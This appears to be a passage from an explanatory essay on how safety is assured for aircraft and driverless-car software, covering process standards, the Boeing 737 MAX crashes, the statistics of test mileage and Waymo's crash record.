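The main difference between Levels A and B of DO-178B was that only Level A required MC/DC. The National Research Council cites a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney that compared aircraft software from both levels. They found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and related to safety. The Council took this to suggest that MC/DC, at least as those developers carried it out, did not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects. It also cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. Three quarters considered its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

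This result is evidence against one expensive requirement, but much weaker evidence against process standards in general. All the software compared had gone through a demanding process, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with software built without one. German and Mooney also examined code rather than counting failures in flight. If the Level A systems were more complicated than the Level B systems, that could have hidden a real benefit.

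In one case from computer security, the official process did badly and other methods did well. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating security products. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level usually sought for commercial products, which took roughly three years after its release and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, the next version, developers added steps such as modelling likely attacks and using tools that search code for errors. According to the National Research Council, one of whose committee members took part in this work at Microsoft, the new version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000 even before it was evaluated under the scheme.

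So some development methods probably reduce faults, even though a certificate may not show who uses them. But two versions of one product are a small sample, and security differs from safety because attackers deliberately look for the parts nobody checked.

It can also be unclear whether a company has followed a standard. DO-178B contained few detailed requirements for checklists, and the National Research Council reports that one evaluator might accept work in which another, relying on personal experience, found many deficiencies. In one survey, 76% of respondents acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent. Extra guidance and training later reduced the variation but made the process more prescriptive.

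The standards may also concentrate on the wrong mistakes. Jackson cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that coding errors were a cause in only 3% of fatal accidents attributed to software. Problems with requirements and with how people used the systems were far more common. This suggests that checks on code matter less than checks on requirements, though the figure may be low partly because checks on code work, as Jackson acknowledges. If developers dropped those checks, it might rise.

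He proposes that developers provide direct evidence by stating the system's critical properties, such as "the patient does not receive an excessive dose of radiation", and arguing from tests and analysis that the finished system has them. This argument would not require evidence that a method works in general. Developers could also focus their effort where it matters most instead of applying the same methods everywhere. The National Research Council recommends the same approach and calls the resulting argument a dependability case, which is close to a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, also centres on a safety case.

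### Process as a filter

Supporters of process standards can cite aviation's safety record. The National Research Council reports that many people credit the certification process for this excellent record, with software implicated in only a handful of incidents. The record is hard to dismiss because aircraft have carried complex software for decades and investigators examine their accidents closely.

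This record doesn't prove that the prescribed methods produced the safety, though. The Council attributes it largely to a culture of meticulous attention to detail and strong aversion to risk, and suggests that much of DO-178B's benefit may come from encouraging that culture. Burdensome processes, including MC/DC, seem to go with more dependable software, even though little evidence shows that they achieve their stated aims. Jackson similarly suggests that this is because companies with the strictest processes attract and reward careful employees.

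If that is right, ISO 26262 works partly as a filter. A company that loses its test results and lets anyone change the code will have trouble meeting the standard, so asking for the records will expose some of the worst developers. Poor records are then a stronger reason to distrust a developer than good records are to trust one. After the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety risk procedures as a contributing factor, but adequate procedures would not have proved that the car could handle jaywalkers.

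The filter works only if the records come from the development work itself. Otherwise, a careless company could buy the same paperwork as a careful one. According to the National Research Council, a vendor seeking Common Criteria evaluation typically hired a specialist contractor to study the product and write the documents that the evaluators wanted. After reading these documents, the evaluators could approve the product without deeply understanding how it worked.

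Process also helps connect the evidence to the product, a use that doesn't depend on culture. Jackson recalls an electronic voting system that officials certified for an election in 2003. The voting booths contained a different version of the software, so the certifiers' findings did not apply to the machines people used. A procedure for tracking versions can prevent this mismatch, which no amount of testing can do.

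Such procedures also matter after release. Between 1992 and 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration attributed 242 recalls of medical devices to faulty software, and the National Research Council reports that 192 of them came from defects that developers introduced while changing the software. A driverless car company that retrains its networks every few weeks faces the same problem. If it can't show which version it tested and what it changed afterwards, even a million miles of good results may not apply to the software its cars now use.

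Jackson therefore thinks that following a development process is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. He rejects certification based on the product alone as firmly as certification based on the process alone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An approved development process can still leave a deadly requirement in place. The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft in March 2017.

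On 29 October 2018 and again on 10 March 2019, a sensor on a Boeing 737 MAX wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was far too high. Each time, the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crew could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS commanded nose-down movement when it received a high angle-of-attack reading, as its designers intended, so a test of that behavior would have passed. The requirement itself was wrong, because it let one faulty sensor trigger the function repeatedly.

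Boeing's hazard analysis had considered unwanted activation of MCAS. Its engineers graded the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement and counter it with a familiar procedure. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the sensor's false reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how all these alerts would affect the pilots.

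The error therefore affected the process as well as the product. Engineers grade a function early, when they may have little more than assumptions about how people will behave, and the grade determines how much scrutiny the function gets. If a wrong assumption leads them to grade it too low, it gets less scrutiny than it needs.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. Defenders of process standards can therefore argue that Boeing ran the process badly, and a better process might well have caught the problem. But the regulator approved the aircraft on the basis of the process Boeing actually ran, and passengers could not tell that it had been run badly. Before the aircraft returned to service,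 Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each high reading. These changes, like Uber's after Tempe, are easy to describe once someone knows they are needed.

Jackson describes an earlier accident with a similar cause. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the designers had required the software to disable it unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed over the water and its wheels did not turn, so the software disabled reverse thrust even though the plane had landed. It then overran the runway.

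In both cases, the designers cared about a fact in the world (the nose is too high, the aircraft is on the ground) but wrote the requirement in terms of a sensor signal. Jackson recommends stating critical properties in terms of the world, because people are then more likely to question whether the signal matches the world. A team building driving software that followed this advice would write "do not hit a person" before writing "brake when the detector reports a pedestrian". It would then have to justify relying on the second requirement to meet the first, which is hard when the detector is a neural network.

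### Which methods still apply to a neural network

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined which of the standard's software methods make sense for a learned component. They counted 75 methods in the 2011 edition, of which 34 concern individual software units, the level at which a neural network would appear. They found that about 40% of the 34 do not apply. (The later count of 83 includes eight coding guidelines, which would explain the difference.)

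Many of the methods are meant for code that a person wrote and another person can read. For example, ISO 26262 recommends that each subprogram have one entry point and one exit point, which makes hand-written code easier to follow. Programmers can apply this rule to the code that runs a neural network, but that doesn't make the network's millions of learned numbers easier to understand.

The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki separates two obstacles: the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting the component. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and calculated what share of the total weight survives each obstacle. If a list had two methods of weight 2 and two of weight 1, and both methods of weight 2 dropped out, the score would be 2 out of 6, or 33%. The results, averaged over the four ASILs, were:

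| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means methods other than testing, such as inspecting a design or walking through code. Interpretability matters a great deal for these methods but hardly at all for testing, because a tester only has to know what the output should be. Salay and Czarnecki observe that someone who could interpret a pedestrian detector might find bad logic in it even without a specification, since everyone knows what pedestrians look like.

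A typical neural network for detecting pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable design. A method that works despite both gaps must also work despite each one alone, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods, by weight, can still be used.

These percentages measure how badly the standard fits a neural network, but not how much less safe the network is. Without knowing how much each method reduces failures, nobody can tell how much safety is lost when some are missing. Losing three quarters of the verification methods might matter enormously, or other kinds of evidence might make up for it. Still, a company that has used only a fraction of the list can't claim the confidence that comes from using all of it.

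Borg and colleagues found similar uncertainty in industry. They held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts, using the example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The participants did not know whether ISO 26262 should count a neural network as a single software unit or as a larger component, or what the standard's requirement for complete test coverage would mean for a neural network. A line that no test has run is an obvious gap in the testing of hand-written code, but a single image of a moose can run nearly every line of a typical neural network's program while engineers still know almost nothing about how the network handles deer.

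The participants also asked whether engineers could treat the network's wrong answers as hardware failures. The idea is attractive because ISO 26262 already allows for occasional hardware failures and sets targets for how rare they must be. But sensors wear out at different times in different cars, whereas every car with the same network is likely to miss the same animal in the same light. A second copy of the network would not help, because it would give the same wrong answer.

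Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, most of them in Europe and most from the automotive or aerospace industries. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found features based on machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Respondents ranked simulated test cases as the most promising of five kinds of solution and process guidelines fourth. The researchers recruited people through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the figures may not represent the industry. The survey also predates the standards that now address AI in cars. Borg and colleagues argued at the time that the gap probably called for new standards, not just updates to ISO 26262.

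### Standards for learned components

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality". The Tempe crash fits this description because the software responded as designed. ISO 26262 focuses on malfunctions and was not written for such cases.

Engineers who use ISO 21448 look for scenarios in which sensor or algorithm limitations, or foreseeable misuse, could make the car dangerous. Low sun might blind a camera, or a passenger might climb into the driver's seat and touch the controls. The engineers can then change the design or restrict the operating domain, and test the car in these scenarios. Under the standard, they also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The work produces a list of conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, along with evidence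 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

This evidence assumes that the search has found enough of the dangerous scenarios. A team can document its search carefully and still never think of a child in a cardboard robot costume. Salay and Czarnecki noted another gap in a draft of the standard. The draft covered hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle, but it had no counterpart to the software requirements in ISO 26262. Engineers who learned that low sun could blind the camera would know to test the car in those conditions, but would find no guidance in the draft on how to train the network.

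ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the development of the AI component. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a safety lifecycle in which developers derive safety requirements for the component, decide what data they need, train and test the component, and monitor it once cars are in use. Developers specify and check a dataset much as they do a software design under ISO 26262. The results include requirements for the component and its data, and evidence that the developers have met them.

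The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle takes the requirements for the whole vehicle as given, as Nolte and colleagues point out, so a team can follow it correctly and still inherit any gaps in those requirements. CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 also does not define how an AI system should reach a particular ASIL. Developers whose pedestrian detector inherits ASIL D can look up what ISO 26262 requires of hand-written code at that level, but neither document gives an equivalent list for a neural network.

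AMLAS, a method from the University of York, describes the work on a single learned component in more detail. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a network that finds road signs in camera images. It has six stages. The example below extends theirs with invented requirements for stop signs:

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
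|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's role, surroundings and hazards | A missed sign could send the car into a junction at speed |
| 2. Requirements | Turns vehicle requirements into requirements for the component | Detect 999 of every 1,000 stop signs from at least 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Specifies and checks the data for training and testing | Include signs at night, in rain and partly behind branches |
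| 4. Learning | Chooses and trains a model, and justifies the choices | Train several networks and record why the team chose one |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on inputs absent from the training data | Count missed signs in images from streets the network has not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the component inside the whole system | Repeat the tests with the car's own camera and computer |

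The stages form a loop. If the tests in stage 5 show that the network misses signs in heavy rain, the team may change the requirements in stage 2 or collect more rainy images in stage 3. At each stage, the team fills in a template for part of an argument, and together these parts become a safety case for the component. An outsider can then see why the team considered its data or tests sufficient and can disagree with a particular step, which a record of completed stages alone would not allow.

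In the second stage, AMLAS requires the team to show that detecting 999 in 1,000 stop signs satisfies the vehicle's safety requirement, and people may disagree about whether it does. At that rate, a taxi that passes 20 stop signs a day will miss one about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such taxis will miss about 20 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on two facts that AMLAS can't supply: how often another car is crossing, and whether the taxi also has a map of the signs.

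Even a good performance figure may measure the wrong problem. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that correctly recognises a sign but misjudges the sign's position. The sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, but the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway. Under a requirement that counts only missed signs, this would be a success. The team has to identify the hazard when it analyses the whole vehicle, before stage 1. AMLAS takes that analysis as its starting point, much as ISO/PAS 8800 does.

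Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. This is evidence that people can follow the method, but not that the resulting components rarely fail. They designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release, and for conventional neural networks more than generative models such as large language models. A road-sign detector fits that description well, but developers of a vision-language-action model would have to adapt the method to follow it.

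## How much testing a safety claim needs

A company that can't work out a failure rate from its development records can try to measure one by driving the finished car and counting the crashes. The method is the same whether programmers wrote the software or it was trained. But human drivers go so far between fatal crashes that a car can cover millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average driver.

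### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of causing a death in each mile it drives. Its chance of driving *t* miles without causing a death is (1 − λ)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−λt). At one death per 100 million miles, the car has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without causing a death and a 5% chance of driving 300 million.

To be 95% sure that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a test so long that a car with a rate of λ would have at most a 5% chance of passing. If α is the chance of passing that the tester will tolerate, e^(−λt) can be no greater than α. Taking logarithms gives:

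*t* ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

To claim with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that its cars have less than one death per 100 million miles, a company has to drive about 300 million miles without a death, because ln(1/α) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% confidence would raise it to 422 million.

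The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, so the same calculation now gives 272 million miles. The 2024 rate of 1.19 gives 252 million. As human driving gets safer, a driverless car has to drive more miles to show that it is at least as safe.

All these figures assume that nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

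### Showing an improvement over human drivers

A company will usually want to claim that its car is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock consider a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and this car about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is barely convincing. After 5 billion miles, the company would have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and it would need 11 billion miles to raise that chance to 80%.

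Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all at 95% confidence:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

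A smaller improvement takes many more miles to detect. If the car were only 5% safer, the company would need to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as exactly known, although it changes from year to year and includes motorcyclists, who die far more often per mile. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would make the required distances longer.

The size of the fleet is easier to dispute. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for system safety engineers, one contributor asked why the calculation used only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

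A fleet of 100,000 cars would solve the problem of time, but Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before releasing the car, and a fleet that large looks more like a release than a test. If those cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die while the company measured the death rate to within 20%. Waymo has also collected many of its driverless miles while carrying passengers.

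### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. They calculated that testers running ten copies at once would wait 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

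The target for cars is much easier to measure than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, which is about 2,700 times the failure rate in the aircraft example. A large fleet can therefore measure a death rate close to that of human drivers within a few years, but nobody could test flight software to its target this way.

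Testing can still take too long if testers repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from data on an experimental program. Its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear.

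Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar slowdown in a military-style command and control system. Each time the system failed, its developers repaired it and continued. These are four of the ten rows in their table, with both times in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Running time divided by time to next failure |
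|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

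They also ask what a perfect test result would justify. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini represent this lack of opinion with a particular prior distribution, which the test turns into a new distribution over the possible failure rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another *s* hours over those rates gives:

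*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure. For a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death, the formula gives a 50% chance of another 100 million without one and a 9% chance of another billion. To reach 95% for the next 100 million, the fleet would need to have already driven 1.9 billion miles without a death.

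Some engineers reject calculations like these altogether. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object that the chance of failure is usually not the same each time a program runs. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, a fleet could drive 275 million miles between April and October without ever driving on an icy road.

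The objection is sound, but it gives a company no reason to drive fewer test miles, because a long clean record can prove even less than the formula suggests if the miles are not alike. Littlewood and Strigini had already required test conditions to match those of real use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they argued that critics who prefer better engineering practices to probabilities must still ask which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability.

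### Using the development process as a starting point

If testing can't provide enough confidence, assessors have to get the rest from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts. The development process is an obvious source of such a belief, but process standards don't include a method for turning it into a number.

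Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes an oddity in how aviation links development work to failure rates. DO-178B set 57 objectives for software at Level C and 65 at Level B, and the wider rules suggest failure rates for the two levels that differ by a factor of 100. It is hard to see how eight more objectives would make software 100 times more reliable. Rushby adopts Littlewood's solution, which is to treat the development process as evidence that the software has no faults at all. Reviews and tests are meant to remove every mistake, so doing more of them could reasonably raise the chance that none remains.

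Call this chance θ, and suppose that if the car's software does have faults, it causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile. A faultless car is certain to complete *t* miles without causing a death, while a faulty one does so with probability e^(−λt). After a clean test, the probability that the car is faultless is therefore:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt))

If θ is 0.5 and λt is 3, the result is about 0.95. An assessor who gave the process even odds of having removed every fault is now 95% sure that it did. For a faulty car with the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, λt reaches 3 at 275 million miles:

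| Belief in no faults before the test | After 92 million clean miles | After 275 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The same clean record leaves one assessor almost certain and another very doubtful, so most of the argument is about the figures in the first column. A company could support its figure with its past projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* of its earlier systems met the required standard, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so. With ten earlier systems, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to measure that resemblance.

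The formula also rests on the assumption that there are only two kinds of car. Suppose faulty software causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate. Then 275 million miles without a death raise the probability that the software has no faults from 50% to only 57%, because a car that kills someone every 900 million miles would probably pass the test too. Passengers might be happy with either car, but the test has not shown that the software is free of faults.

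### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who wants to avoid choosing λ would normally have to state how likely every possible failure rate is. People find this very difficult, and a guess made for convenience can determine the result. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed asking the assessor for a single belief and assuming the worst about everything else. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

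Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a car has no faults that could kill anyone, but makes no claim about how dangerous the car is if it does have such faults. Before any driving, a faulty car might kill someone on every mile, so the chance of a death on the first mile could be as high as 50%. The same reasoning earlier gave one fatal crash every twenty miles.

A car that killed someone on every mile would have failed immediately, so clean miles rule it out. A car with an extremely low death rate would pass but do little harm. After 275 million clean miles, the worst case is between these extremes, a faulty car that causes about 0.46 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor would believe there is a 22% chance that the car on the road is this faulty one, so the expected rate is 0.22 × 0.46, or about 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is less than a tenth of the human rate, however the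 assessor's unstated beliefs are distributed.

If the initial belief in no faults is 10%, the limit rises to about 0.4. If it is zero, the calculation gives no useful limit. Bishop and colleagues warn that the method can give very pessimistic results until there is extensive failure-free evidence. Even a small initial belief in no faults makes the results much less pessimistic, so that belief needs good support.

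Such support is hard to find for a learned driver. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) associates perfection with simple software, as do Littlewood and Rushby. Perfection in Rushby's sense also depends on correct requirements, and a learned driver has no complete set of requirements. The developers of a pedestrian detector usually know that it isn't perfect, because they have counted the pedestrians it missed in testing.

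They could claim instead that none of these misses will ever lead to a death, because the car has other sensors and the detector gets another image a fraction of a second later. That claim would have to hold for every combination of misses, speeds and road users the car will meet. Zhao also considers "quasi-perfection", a weaker claim that allows extremely rare failures. It suits a neural network better, but someone would still have to explain why a particular training process should produce such a low failure rate.

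### Testing with fewer road miles

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with methods such as simulation and scenario testing, but warn that even these may not establish safety before a car is released. Each method requires fewer road miles because it relies on an assumption that road driving would have tested.

A thousand computers, each simulating a car at 25 miles per hour and running ten times faster than real time, could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but this evidence relies on the simulated world resembling the real one. In 1993, Butler and Finelli saw little hope in faster testing for flight controls, partly because those programs already used the full capacity of their computers. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that the remaining doubt was about the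 equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct.

Simulating more miles does not make up for an unrealistic simulator. If a programmer made every simulated pedestrian walk at a steady speed, no one would trip and fall in front of the car, even in billions of miles. A clean record in simulation also doesn't help if the network recognises simulated people more easily than real ones. If engineers are 90% sure that a simulator is realistic enough, there is still a 10% chance that they can learn little from its results, however many miles they simulate.

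Scenario testing skips the uneventful miles. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans once every 100,000 miles, and a company wants these encounters to cause fewer than 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The car must then cause a death in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs about 30,000 tests of the scenario without a death, by the zero-failure bound. The car would have to drive about 3 billion miles on the road to have that many encounters.

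This calculation is based on one encounter per 100,000 miles. If encounters are ten times as frequent on the streets where the car will work, the limit on deaths is ten times as high. The 30,000 tests also have to include short pedestrians, wet roads and badly parked vans about as often as they occur in reality. Even then, the company has covered only one scenario. It also has to add the risks from all the others and allow for scenarios missing from its catalogue. As Rueß and Burton objected, nobody knows how to tell when such a catalogue is large enough.

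Companies can also count events that are less serious but more common than deaths, such as injuries or passing within half a metre of a cyclist. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, and a fleet needs to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To infer a death rate from this, the company has to assume that its driverless cars have about the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers.

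That assumption is doubtful. A driverless car monitors the road constantly, even in slow traffic, so it might avoid most of the minor collisions that give people sore necks. The same car might fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway. Its injury rate could halve while its death rate rose, and the company would not find out until its cars had driven far enough to measure the death rate. Near misses are more common than injuries, but their connection to deaths is even less certain.

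### Updates and new cities

The formulas above assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing its software. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even repairing a known fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the software.

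A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks covers 12 million miles with each version. If nobody dies, the zero-failure bound shows with 95% confidence that the version causes fewer than 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. To lower that bound to the human rate, the fleet would have to keep the same software for more than two and a half years without a death.

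A developer can reply that each new version is mostly the old one. Before releasing it, the developer can replay earlier drives, rerun its scenarios and check that the new version does at least as well. It can then install the update in a few cars before the rest. This is a good way to catch serious mistakes, because a fault that killed someone every million miles on average would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths in 3 million miles. But a fault that killed someone every 100 million miles would probably go unnoticed until after the next update.

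How much of the old record carries over therefore depends on how well the developer understands the change. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers in other fields build trust through small improvements, but the argument works only if the parts interact in simple ways and each version stays in use long enough to build a convincing record. An engineer who changes how long the car waits at a stop sign can say which situations this affects, but retraining a network can change its behavior in any situation. Tests on old scenarios can show that the network still handles those, but they can't justify adding the old miles to the new ones as if nothing had changed.

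Moving to a new city can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles were in snow. The whole record supports an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but the 2.75 million snowy miles alone support an upper limit of 109. In a city where 20% of the driving is in snow, the same record is compatible with about 22 deaths per 100 million miles. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where operating conditions different from Ariane 4's had a catastrophic effect on the software.

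Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping separate records for different conditions. They argue that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for learned components, whose performance depends strongly on the situation. Their method divides the operating domain into situations such as "rain, strong wind, night", estimates how reliable a component is in each, and weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs. When they applied it to a network that detects people and vehicles, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that did not show up in a single overall rate.

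With records like these, a company moving to a snowy city could keep its evidence about dry roads and concentrate its new tests on snow. Some of the evidence could come from running the component in "shadow mode", as Tesla does with networks that run silently in customers' cars. But someone still has to choose which situations the records distinguish. If the new city has trams and the records don't separate streets with tram tracks from those without, they will show plenty of evidence for "dry, calm, daytime" and no sign that evidence about tram tracks is missing.

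## What driverless cars have shown on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. A fleet would have to drive almost exactly that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of US drivers. Waymo, which publishes its mileage and crashes, reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

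### Three serious crashes against 58

Waymo gives the reduction more exactly as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. That means human drivers would have had 58 crashes, and Waymo's cars had 3. Judging by the city figures, one of those 3 was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. The 95% interval for Waymo's true average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, which is 85% to 99% below 58. With an average of 8.8, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of seeing three or more with an average of 0.6.

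The count may also rise. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Even if three more crashes were added, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about deaths. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being involved in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles in and around four of Waymo's cities. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such cases over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

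Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. If none were, that would be good evidence that its cars kill less often than human drivers do, but the evidence would be weak if all three were.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The 58 crashes are an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100 miles. A fleet that counts every crash its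 own cars are in should be compared with the rate per driver, which here is one crash per 100 miles.

People don't report every crash to the police, whereas US rules require operators of driverless cars to report any crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that a federal study estimated go unreported. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, or 82% fewer. Without it, the human figure would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figure for serious-injury crashes, so that benchmark may slightly understate how often human drivers have them.

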